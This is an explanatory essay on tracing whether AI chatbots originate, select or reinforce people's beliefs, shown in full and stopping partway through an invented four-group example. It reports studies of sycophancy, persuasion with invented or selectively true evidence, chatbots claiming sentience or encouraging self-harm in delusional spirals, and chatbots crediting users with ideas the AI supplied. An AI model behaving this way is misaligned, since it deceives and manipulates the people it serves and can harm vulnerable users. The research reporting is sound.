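A new concept can let people form beliefs that they previously had no way to state. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), discusses the term "sexual harassment", which American activists introduced in the 1970s. Women who had experienced it already knew what had happened in each incident, but the term let them form new beliefs about those incidents. Someone who applied the removal test quickly could wrongly conclude that the term gave them nothing new.

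Listing only the incidents is a mistake, because someone who applies the term also asserts that the incidents are of one kind and that this kind is a wrong, not just flirting or bad luck. People can dispute both assertions, and many did. Both remain if we replace the term with a plain description, so the new concept brought new claims with it.

Other terms are only abbreviations. Bhat and colleagues use "reactive writing" for writing in which people start by judging a suggestion instead of developing their own ideas. Replacing the term with its definition would make a sentence longer without changing its meaning. Their claim that AI assistants cause people to write this way is separate, and depends on the interviews and session logs.

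An AI system could do either. Suppose a chatbot tells Ana about "toll shock", its own name for a fall in shop takings during the first months of a congestion charge, before drivers get used to paying. If nobody had already claimed that takings fall and recover in this way, the chatbot originated both the claim and the name. Later Ana walks past a closed bakery and decides that toll shock made it close. The concept came from the chatbot, but the claim about the bakery is hers. In the bixonimania case, people invented the disease and the chatbot made the claim, telling a user that she had it.

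The removal test checks whether the words of an answer carry any claims that the person lacked. Ana had the concepts of a tax and a commuter long before she opened the chatbot, so any claims those concepts carry were not new to her. The test can therefore still separate a new framing from a new claim even if, as a critic might argue, every frame makes a claim because it uses concepts and concepts carry claims.

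The critic has a better case when the leftover item is a value. "A tax on commuters" suggests that it is unfair to charge people for getting to work. If Ana already believed that but hadn't applied it here, the phrase framed the issue. If she had never believed it, the phrase gave her a new evaluative claim. She may be unable to tell which, because people often discover what they value only when somebody appeals to it. An investigator should leave such cases undecided. The 23 per cent figure is still a new claim, though, and the two descriptions of the disease programmes are still the same facts in different words.

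A new framing can also be an original achievement, and in mathematics it often is. In 1901 Helge von Koch showed that the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeros of a function, is equivalent to a statement about how closely a formula predicts the number of primes below *x*. In one sense he only restated the question, but his proof that the two versions are equivalent established a claim that the original hypothesis did not contain. An AI system that reformulates a problem in this way may originate the theorem that links the two versions, even though people had already asked the question.

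## Separating selection among human views from origination

In Ana's third conversation, the chatbot presented only one of six published positions on the congestion charge, the retailers' case against it. She might have come to support the charge if the chatbot had given her the bus users' case instead.

### How a view gets into the answer

Several processes make some views more likely than others to appear in a chatbot's answer, even if the chatbot doesn't read all six positions and pick one, as an editor would.

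- **Training text.** A view that people have expressed often and in many wordings is usually more likely to appear in a model's output than a view found on a single web page. If retailers in other cities have objected to such charges for years, the model may have learned their case without ever receiving the leaflet from Ana's city.
- **Search.** A search tool gives the model only a few pages. If the retailers' page ranks first and the cyclists' page ranks fortieth, the cyclists' position will probably not reach the model.
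- **The prompt.** "What is wrong with the congestion charge?" asks for objections, so the supporters' positions are unlikely to appear. Instructions that a company adds to every conversation can have the same effect.
- **Reward.** If the people who compare answers during training prefer short, confident ones, the model may learn to present one position rather than six.

An investigator can vary these one at a time. If the retailers' case appears in 90 of 100 answers with search on and in 30 of 100 with it off, search accounts for much of its dominance. Separating the effect of the training text from that of the later rewards is harder because it requires a copy of the model from before post-training, which outsiders rarely have.

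The 2025 experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues included a selection step that is easy to observe. At each turn of a conversation, a model wrote at least 12 candidate replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, chose which reply to send. This made two openly available Llama models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

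### Sober's classroom

An example from the philosopher Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) helps to separate selection from origination. Suppose a school admits children to a room only if they can read. The rule explains why the room is full of readers, but it doesn't explain why any of the children can read. For that, we would have to look at their lessons and their parents. Sober argued that natural selection can similarly explain why a population consists of long-necked giraffes, but not why a particular giraffe has a long neck.

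In Ana's case, the views are like the children and the chatbot's answer is like the room. The search ranking and the wording of her question can explain why the retailers' argument is in the answer. To find out why the retailers expect an empty high street, we would have to ask what they know or fear about their customers. If the chatbot gives their argument to 100,000 residents, selection explains why it has spread so widely, but it still came from the retailers.

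The school selected children who could already read, whereas the chatbot selected the retailers' case, and Ana came to believe it because the chatbot presented it. Selection can therefore explain the holder-level origin of her belief.

Sometimes a view is common among a chatbot's users because of who chooses to use it. If a chatbot is popular with drivers who already oppose the charge, a survey will find many opponents among its users even if the chatbot has never changed anyone's mind.

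### Selection needs a contrast

To say that a system selected a view, we have to name the view it could have presented instead. In *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, Birch (2012) quotes an example from Sober (1995). A sweet tooth explains why a diner orders dessert, but not why the waiter brings cake rather than ice cream. Likewise, Ana's curiosity explains why she read something about the charge rather than nothing, but not why she read the retailers' case rather than the bus users'.

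The contrast also determines whether selection is the right kind of explanation. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*, separates two questions about an organism that has some adaptation. Sober accepts that selection may explain why this organism is present rather than a different one without the adaptation, but he thinks it cannot explain why this organism has the adaptation rather than lacking it. For Ana, the corresponding questions are why she read the retailers' case rather than another group's, and why the retailers forecast an empty high street rather than a busier one. The chatbot's selection bears only on the first.

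The but-for test can miss causes here, as it did when Ana heard the forecast from both the chatbot and Marta. Suppose the search tool ranks the cyclists' page too low to retrieve it, and the company has also told the model not to cite campaign groups. Correcting only one of these would still leave the cyclists out, so an investigator who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause. Birch recommends a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which starts with the most plausible way the alternative outcome could have happened and then lists what would have had to be different. Here the list includes both the ranking and the instruction.

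### Neander's reply

Karen Neander, another philosopher of biology, objected to Sober's account in 1988 and again in 1995. She argued that repeated selection changes which variants arise. Suppose an adaptation needs two genetic changes, A and B, and one animal in 1,000 has A. If animals with A leave more offspring until the whole population has it, a mutation that produces B becomes 1,000 times more likely to occur in an animal that has A. Selection did not cause that mutation, but it made the combination of A and B much more likely.

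According to Helgeson, the two sides agree about the biology but disagree about whether a particular organism could have existed with different traits. Helgeson argues that both sides need an account of what makes it the same organism. That problem does not arise for claims, because a claim with different content is a different claim. Birch notes that even philosophers who side with Sober about individuals accept that selection can explain how a *type* of trait originates. A claim is more like a type than an individual, since many people can state the same one.

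Neander's point applies to repeated prompting. Suppose a campaigner wants an argument with four features, each of which appears independently in one draft out of ten. If she asks for unrelated drafts, she will need 10,000 on average to find one with all four. If she instead keeps a draft with the first feature, asks for variations until one adds the second, and so on, she will need about ten drafts for each feature, or 40 in total. The lower figure assumes that she can recognise partial success and that the variations keep the features already found.

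Repeating a selection does not turn it into origination. If Ana asks ten times for published positions and keeps the one she likes best, she is still choosing from what people have published. The system can originate a claim when it writes new variants of what the filter kept. Suppose a draft in the campaigner's seventh round claims that night-shift nurses would pay more in a year than the council's own executives. If neither she nor any source had made that claim, it originated in the system, even though her earlier choices made it more likely to appear. If she had typed the comparison into her prompt, it would have originated with her.

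In Hackenburg and colleagues' method, each chosen reply becomes part of the conversation that the next candidates continue, so each choice affects which replies the model can write next. The model that chooses the replies is also part of the system. If a claim first appeared in the last reply and came from no earlier statement, the whole system would have originated it, and which of the two models contributed more wouldn't change the verdict on that claim.

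### Experiments on political opinions

In the same experiments, the researchers decided which position the AI would argue for, and the model chose the supporting material. They randomly assigned British adults to a persuasive conversation or to a control group without one, and measured their opinions before and after. The conversations covered 707 issues, used 19 models, and lasted nine minutes on average. Some positions came from opinion polls, and GPT-4o drafted others.

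The researchers also varied the strategy in the prompt. When they told a model to focus on facts and evidence, participants' opinions moved by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, was less effective than the basic instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant, or training it on such information, never added more than one point.

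Later training affected persuasiveness more than personal information did. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. The share of its claims that were accurate was also 12.5 percentage points lower. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how their training differed, but the comparison shows that a developer can change both what a model tells people and how much it persuades them without building a larger model.

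### Experiments on conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI model had substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they tried to find out why by removing possible causes one at a time. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued against the theory, and the participant rated their confidence again.

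| What the researchers did | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
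| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so the other changes may have had smaller, undetected effects. Still, the results fit the explanation that the AI system was selecting among human views. People have published a great deal of evidence against popular conspiracy theories. Hardly anyone could recall the part that answers a particular believer's reasons, but an AI system can supply it within seconds.

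*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan 2025) describes a related experiment, which tested whether it matters that people know they are talking to an AI. Esther Boissin, Costello and others told some of the 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". GPT-4o wrote all the replies. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points and belief in other doubtful ideas by about 6, whichever label participants saw, though only 45 per cent of the "expert" group later described the speaker as human. Boissin told Dolan that a person with the same knowledge could probably have had a similar effect. If so, the proportional cause of the change is the evidence, and it is an unnecessary detail that a machine supplied it.

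Trust still has some influence. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, the effect was about 2.1 points larger for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. But people whose trust was well below average still moved 10.7 points more than the control group.

The same ability can also increase people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then instructed a model to argue for or against it. With standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. One instruction in the prompt therefore determined which side of an existing dispute people heard.

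The next table covers only the conversations in which the researchers told the model to argue *for* the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
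| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so belief fell. The other three models in the last four rows usually complied. The researchers had explicitly allowed all four to invent evidence. A developer's training can therefore override the selection specified in a prompt, though in this experiment it did so for only one of the four models.

### How much of the content already existed

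No study appears to have measured how much of the persuasive content in such conversations people had already stated. Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy instead, rating 81 per cent of 466,769 claims as accurate. In the set-ups they estimated to be most persuasive, 29.7 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

It would be a mistake to read the inaccurate share as the originated share, because a false claim can be old and an accurate one can be new. If *i* is the share of claims that are inaccurate, *a* the share of inaccurate claims that originated in the system, and *b* the share of accurate claims that did, then

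originated share = *i* × *a* + (1 − *i*) × *b*

The political experiments give *i* as 0.19 but do not give *a* or *b*, so the values used for those here are invented. If half the inaccurate claims and 2 per cent of the accurate ones were new, the originated share would be about 11 per cent. If only a tenth of the inaccurate claims were new, with *b* unchanged, it would be about 3.5 per cent. To measure the share, researchers could take a random sample of claims from a model with public training text, then search that text and any retrieved pages for earlier statements of each claim.

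The inaccurate claims show that the model did more than select sound human evidence in these conversations. But a model can mislead people without inventing much. In the conspiracy experiments with GPT-4o, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which the model argued for a theory raised belief, by 10.7 points without safeguards, 11.5 with the standard model and 5.1 under the instruction to be accurate. Yet a fact-checking model rated 91 per cent of the theories as false. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression. A model can do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

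Combining published facts can produce a new conclusion, as it did in the AI Overviews. In these experiments, however, participants named the theories themselves before the conversation began. The effect on their belief in those theories is therefore clear evidence that a system can change people's confidence in a claim it did not originate.

### Moving opinion without a new claim

Suppose 120,000 residents of Ana's city each read one position on the charge, and one in ten adopts the position they read. If the six groups' leaflets reach equal numbers of people, each group wins 2,000 supporters. Now suppose the residents all ask the same chatbot instead, and it presents the retailers' case in half of its answers and divides the other half equally among the other five groups. The retailers win 6,000 supporters, three times as many as before, and each of the other groups wins 1,200. In both cases,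 12,000 people adopt a position, and every position is one that a local group had already published.

The size of this effect depends on what the chatbot is compared with. If the retailers could afford to send leaflets to half the residents and the other groups shared the rest, the chatbot would have changed nothing. Equal coverage is not necessarily the right standard, because some positions have better evidence or are held by more people.

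Newspapers select views too, but readers of different newspapers see different selections. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most users of language models rely on a few systems, mainly ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so one update can shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2026 that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics. A system can change beliefs without being told to persuade anyone. In the conspiracy experiments, instructing the AI only to inform people did not noticeably reduce the change in belief. However, participants in these studies were paid, and people may not be willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes in everyday life.

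How far a selected view spreads also depends on whether the people who hear it pass it on. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a mock social media post before and after a conversation with an AI model, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against a conspiracy theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by fewer than nine points, and neither rise was clearly distinguishable from chance, even though each model had raised private belief by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale. Measuring only private belief would probably overestimate how far these participants would spread the theory.

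## Recognising reinforcement of a belief already held

In Ana's fourth conversation, the chatbot agreed with doubts she already had about the congestion charge. An investigator can call this reinforcement only if they know what she believed beforehand.

A belief counts as already held if the person leaned towards the claim before talking to the chatbot. If Ana goes from 60 per cent sure to 80 per cent, the chatbot has reinforced her belief, but if she goes from 40 to 60, it has changed her mind. Someone who starts at exactly 50 fits neither description, so reporting their confidence before and after the conversation is safer than arguing over the label.

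Sustained confidence is harder to detect than raised confidence because nothing visibly changes. Detecting it requires comparing the person with somebody who got a different answer. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, participants' confidence rose slightly with an ordinary chatbot but fell sharply with random examples. Confidence rose by 9.5 points when the researchers instructed a chatbot to supply examples that fitted each participant's guess, and fell by 20.6 points when they instructed another to supply examples that contradicted it. The small rise with the ordinary chatbot was statistically equivalent to the rise with the chatbot instructed to confirm guesses.

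### Sycophancy

Chatbots tend to agree with the user, often at the expense of the truth. This tendency is called *sycophancy*. Batista and Griffiths cite tests from 2025 in which a user's remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to accept wrong answers 63.7 per cent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent across seven model families, and newer models may do better or worse.

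Training that rewards agreeable answers is one likely reason a model reinforces a belief the user already holds, but Batista and Griffiths mention others. A model may treat a request for help with a hypothesis as a request to support it, or favour examples that fit the conversation so far.

Agreement is sycophantic when the system would also have agreed with the opposite claim. Agreement alone does not show this, since the user may be right. Batista and Griffiths give the example of a user who asks whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter, and gets an affirming reply either way. An investigator can run the same check on Ana's chatbot by starting two fresh conversations, one that opens with doubts about the charge and one that opens with enthusiasm.

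### How much agreement should count

Suppose Ana is 60 per cent confident that the charge will do more harm than good. She assumes that the chatbot agrees with a claim 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 30 per cent of the time when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, then gives her confidence after the chatbot agrees:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82

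Out of 100 such claims, 60 would be true, and the chatbot would agree with 54 of those. It would also agree with 12 of the 40 false ones. So 54 of its 66 agreements, or about 82 per cent, would be correct.

Suppose the chatbot really agrees 90 per cent of the time, whether a claim is true or false. Given 60 true claims and 40 false ones, it would agree with 54 of the true claims and 36 of the false ones. Of the 90 claims it agrees with, 60 per cent are true, so Ana's confidence should stay at 60 per cent. If it agrees with 90 per cent of true claims and 70 per cent of false ones, her confidence should rise only to about 66 per cent.

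The mistake grows if she keeps asking. If she keeps her original assumptions and counts a second agreement as new evidence, her confidence rises to 93 per cent, and a third agreement raises it to almost 98. But the later agreements are not independent of the first, because the model is continuing a conversation in which it has already agreed with her.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly rational user who makes this kind of mistake for 100 rounds. She begins undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she states an opinion, choosing each claim with a probability that matches her current confidence in it, and the chatbot reports one of two pieces of evidence. When it replies impartially, it picks one at random. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever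 best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. She assumes every reply is impartial.

The simulated user almost never became 99 per cent sure of the false claim when the chatbot was impartial, but did so in half of the 10,000 conversations when every reply was sycophantic. The sycophantic chatbot favoured neither claim. Its replies amplified whichever opinion the user happened to state first.

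Limiting the chatbot to true evidence made false certainty rarer but did not prevent it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report.

Warning users about sycophancy also helped, but less than one might expect from Ana's arithmetic. Ana knows exactly how often her chatbot agrees, while the warned users in the simulation had to work it out from the replies. When most replies were sycophantic, they noticed and on average learned little from them. When between 10 and 50 per cent were sycophantic, false certainty was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. The simulation shows that people can become falsely certain without reasoning badly, but it cannot show how often this happens to real people.

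### Delusional spirals

A *delusional spiral* is a long exchange with a chatbot that leaves someone highly confident in an outlandish belief. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began by using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. The word "spiral" suggests that a small existing belief grew larger, but this needs to be established in each case. If the chatbot was the first to mention a false universe, it did more than reinforce a belief Torres already held.

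Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some had answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Where the model could be identified, it was mostly GPT-4o, which is several generations old. The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 53 codes for message content, and cut these to 28.

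| Category | Number of codes | What the codes mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6, all for the chatbot | Restating the user's points, praising them, dismissing counterevidence, claiming that others admire the user, claiming grand significance, claiming a unique bond |
| Relationship | 4, two for each side | Romantic interest, friendship |
| Delusional content | 8, four for each side | Endorsing a delusion, mystical themes, treating the chatbot as sentient; also the user treating it as a person and the chatbot misstating its abilities |
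| Harm | 8, six for the chatbot | The user's suicidal or violent thoughts, and whether the chatbot acknowledges the feelings, discourages the act or facilitates it |
| Mental health | 2, both for the user | Isolation, a stated diagnosis |

A Gemini model then applied the codes, reading each message together with the three before it. To check its work, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.613 among the people and 0.566 between the model and their majority view. The model's mistakes were mostly false positives. Among 280 messages picked at random, it found the feature in 49, while the human majority found it in 25. Many of the reported rates may therefore be too high.

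By the model's count, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs, and ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent. The paper gives two figures for chatbot messages with any mark of sycophancy, more than 70 per cent and more than 80 per cent. These include messages that restate what the user said, which isn't necessarily flattery. The researchers checked the rarer, more serious codes by hand and confirmed 69 messages with suicidal thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 per cent.

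None of the 28 codes records who introduced an idea. The code for endorsing a delusion applies equally to the first mention of a theory and its hundredth repetition. The rates show that both sides endorsed delusions and that the chatbots rarely stopped affirming the users, but not how many of the delusions started with a chatbot. They also cannot show that sycophancy caused the spirals, because the study has no comparison group of ordinary users, whose chatbots may have flattered them just as often.

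The researchers' short summaries of each log give more detail about origin. One participant asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot created a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together. The chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics led another participant to believe in a way of seeing into the future. A third devised a ritual greeting to verify the chatbot's identity, and the exchanges then became increasingly ritualised. If these summaries are accurate, "reinforcement" describes some of the 19 cases much better than others.

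### Who keeps a delusion going

A companion study, *The Dynamics of Delusion*, examines which side drives such a conversation forward. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) classified 390,447 messages from 19 users by whether each endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, every endorsement makes later endorsements more likely, and this influence fades over time. They estimated the influence of the user on the chatbot, of the chatbot on the user, and of each on its own later messages.

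Users had a strong but brief influence. Just after an endorsement of a delusion, the user's effect on the chatbot was more than four times as strong as the chatbot's effect on the user, but after about two turns the chatbot's effect was stronger. The largest effect overall was the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, its earlier endorsements roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again. That makes sense, because a chatbot works by continuing a text that includes its previous replies.

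The model fitted the logs significantly worse when Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user. So the chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Mehta and colleagues caution that this does not prove causation, since something outside the logs could affect both the user and the chatbot.

The yes-or-no labels also do not identify which delusion a message endorses. If a user drops a delusion about telepathy and takes up one about faster-than-light travel, the data may show one unbroken run of endorsements. The study is therefore evidence about what sustains delusional talk, but it does not establish who began any particular belief.

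### Beliefs that two sides build together

A conversation can end in a belief that neither side stated at the start. Suppose Ana complains to a chatbot that the council's consultation on the charge was short. The chatbot replies that the council had probably made up its mind already. Ana mentions a developer with plans for the high street, and the chatbot suggests that the plans and the charge are connected. She asks whether shops with lower takings would sell their premises more cheaply. The chatbot says yes and adds that this must be the purpose of the charge. Ana now believes that the council designed the charge to help a developer buy up the high street.

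To trace such a belief, an investigator can divide it into parts and look for the first message in the conversation that contains each one.

| Part of the belief | Who introduced it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The consultation was short | Ana | Stated it |
| The council had already decided | Chatbot | Stated it as probable |
| A developer has plans for the high street | Ana | Stated it |
| The plans and the charge are connected | Chatbot | Suggested it |
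| Lower takings would make premises cheaper | Ana | Asked about it |
| Cheaper premises are the purpose of the charge | Chatbot | Stated it |

Ana supplied half the parts of the accusation, but the whole accusation first appears in the chatbot's last reply. It originated in the system unless the model took it from an earlier statement, such as a post by a local campaigner.

The last column matters because a question can introduce a claim without asserting it. If Ana had asked, "Is the charge meant to make the premises cheaper?", she would have introduced the accusation herself. But she would have come to believe it because the chatbot said "yes", so that answer would be the holder-level origin of her belief.

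The system's role can also change during the conversation. Once Ana accepts the accusation, every later agreement from the chatbot reinforces a belief that it originated. Someone who starts reading at the fortieth message would see only a chatbot agreeing with what Ana already believes.

Tracing where a belief originated also requires the whole record. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the result into many new conversations and kept revising it. Someone who read only one of those conversations would see the user introduce the idea at the start. ChatGPT's records can also branch, for example when a user asks for a new version of a reply, and Moore and colleagues followed only one branch of each conversation. If Ana read an idea in a reply, asked for another version, and then typed the idea herself,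 the idea would appear to be hers in a transcript of the final branch.

### Attribution laundering

Chatbots sometimes tell users that an idea was theirs when it was not. Tuor (2026) calls this *attribution laundering* in *Dead Cognitions*, an essay written with Anthropic's model Claude. In such cases, the system does the substantial thinking and then credits the user with the result, typically by writing "building on your insight" or "as you noted" before a conclusion the user had not reached.

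The essay compares two replies to a muddled question. One says that the user may be conflating two issues and offers to separate them. The other says that the user is touching on an important tension and offers to draw it out. Tuor expects people who compare answers during training to prefer the second almost every time, which would teach models to write that way. This is plausible, but the essay reports no experiment to test it.

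The essay does include one documented example. Tuor asked Claude to colour the text by who had contributed each idea, and the result was 28 per cent human and 72 per cent AI. In one of his prompts, which the essay reprints, he corrects Claude for crediting him with spotting a gap in the existing research, when Claude had done the literature review. He also points out that the colour coding was his own idea. If Claude had claimed that idea for itself, it made mistakes in both directions, which would suggest poor tracking of credit as much as flattery.

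This habit can mislead an investigator by making origination look like reinforcement. If the chatbot introduces the accusation against the council with "as you suspected", the transcript seems to show that Ana already leaned towards it. The investigator should ignore the phrase and look for an earlier message in which she expressed that suspicion. Ana may not check her earlier messages, and may come to remember a suspicion she never had.

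### Remembering whose idea it was

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people remember where their ideas came from. They gave 184 people eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean, and asked for five short ideas on each. Participants had to take the ideas from a chatbot for half the problems and worked alone on the rest. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again with the chatbot half the time. About a week later they saw the sentences again, mixed with unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea and the wording were their own or came with AI support.

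| Source of the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85.2 |
| Participant | With AI | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | With AI | 79.3% | 78.9 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 80.0 |

In the last row, people did worse than they would have by guessing. When they took an idea from the chatbot and wrote about it in their own words, they later claimed the idea as their own more often than not. Their confidence barely fell, and in the two mixed conditions it did not predict whether they were right. People who had forgotten where an idea came from guessed that it was their own an estimated 57 per cent of the time, according to a further analysis.

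These results can be used to estimate how often people are right about where an idea came from. Suppose someone has written up 200 ideas alone, 100 of her own and 100 from a chatbot. At the rates in the table, she would claim about 92 of her own ideas and 62 of the chatbot's, so she would be right about 60 per cent of the time when she says an idea was hers. That is hardly better than the 50 per cent one would assume without asking her. She would attribute 38 of the chatbot's ideas and 8 of her own to AI, so she would be right about 83 per cent of the time when she says an idea came from the chatbot.

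The experiment may exaggerate the problem for beliefs that people care about. The ideas were only a few words long, and participants had no stake in them. The test also showed them the sentences they had written but not the original ideas, so someone who remembered writing a sentence might easily have assumed the idea was theirs too. But a long conversation about politics mixes the person's and the AI's contributions much more thoroughly than this task did.

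### What a user's own account can establish

Judging whether an AI system reinforced a belief requires knowing what the person believed beforehand, and often the only evidence is the person's own recollection. Zindulka and colleagues tested people's memory of where ideas came from, not of how confident they had been, so their results don't give an error rate for "I already thought so". But people who adopt a chatbot's idea and put it into their own words seem likely to believe mistakenly that they already held it, especially if the chatbot has told them the idea was theirs.

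Other people have reasons to make the opposite mistake. The participants in the study by Moore and colleagues came forward because they felt that chatbots had harmed them, so they may attribute to the chatbot suspicions they already had. The researchers could check such accounts against the logs, which isn't possible in a survey that only asks people where their beliefs came from.

A user's account is more useful for things that no log records, such as whether she read a reply to the end or heard the same claim from a friend that evening. The complete log is better evidence of who said what first. Something she wrote before the conversation shows what she believed then better than either her account or the log. If Ana emailed Ben a week before the conversation that the charge worried her, she was already leaning against it. If she says she had always suspected the council, but says so only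 after a chatbot has cast suspicion on it, her word is weak evidence that she did.

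## When influence can be divided into shares

Chat logs and old emails may show that a chatbot and Ana's neighbour Marta both helped to convince her that the congestion charge will empty the high street. We might then ask how much of her belief came from each, and expect an answer like "60 per cent from the chatbot". Such an answer assigns each cause a *share*, a fraction of the outcome, and the shares have to add up to the whole. Whether the influence can be divided this way depends on how the causes combined.

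### Contribution and difference

How much a cause mattered can mean how much it *contributed* to the outcome, or how much *difference* it made compared with what would have happened without it. Elliott Sober drew this distinction in 1988 in *Apportioning causal responsibility* (reprinted as Sober, 2010), which begins with a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. Physics has a separate law for the size of each force. Suppose gravity gives the particle 3 units of acceleration and electricity gives it 2 in the same direction. Both questions then have the same answer for gravity. It contributed 3 of the 5 units, and it made a difference of 3 because the particle would have accelerated by only 2 without it.

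Sober contrasts the particle with the height of someone called Jane. Her genes and her environment both caused her height, but neither could have produced any of it alone, so there is no fact about how many centimetres each contributed. We can still ask what difference each made, but only by comparison with a chosen alternative. Suppose Jane is 170 cm tall and would have reached 168 cm on her country's average diet and 155 cm in a famine. Her diet made a difference of 2 cm compared with the average diet or 15 cm compared with a famine, and we can't tell from Jane's case alone which comparison to use.

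Sober concluded that different sciences understand relative importance differently. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, replies that his difference formula, the actual outcome minus the outcome under a chosen alternative, covers both cases. His example is a corn plant that grows to 145 cm from an expensive seed strain with a powerful fertiliser. Without plant genes, or in an environment where nothing grows, its height would be zero, so genes and environment each have an effect of 145 cm, and so do the two together. But the powerful fertiliser added 45 cm compared with the average of the other two on sale, while the expensive strain added only 7.5 cm compared with the other two strains.

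None of these numbers is a share of the plant's height. The first pair adds up to twice the height, and the second pair to little more than a third of it. Northcott's formula gives "the fertiliser mattered more" a clear meaning by comparing differences, without dividing up the 145 cm.

### Causes that add up and causes that interact

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*, Mill described the pattern that makes the particle case easy. Causes *compose* when their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other. Chemical causes often don't compose. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, so nobody could work out its properties by adding up theirs.

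Mill also noticed that more of the same cause can produce a different kind of effect. Some heat makes an object expand, twice as much melts it, and three times as much decomposes it. There is no ratio between expanding and melting. Beliefs can change in a similar way. One source may leave Ana vaguely worried about the shops, while a second leads her to give up her own shop's lease.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact to produce a single event, we cannot, even in principle, measure how much each contributed. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), first published in 1974, illustrates this with two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can fairly measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the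 volume of bricks.

### Two sources that work better together

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to four groups, which hear a claim from a chatbot, from a neighbour, from both or from nobody. They then ask everyone whether the claim is true. The table gives invented figures for the percentage in each group who believe it.

| | Not from a neighbour | From a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| **Not from a chatbot** | 10% | 25% |
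| **From a chatbot** | 20% | 80% |

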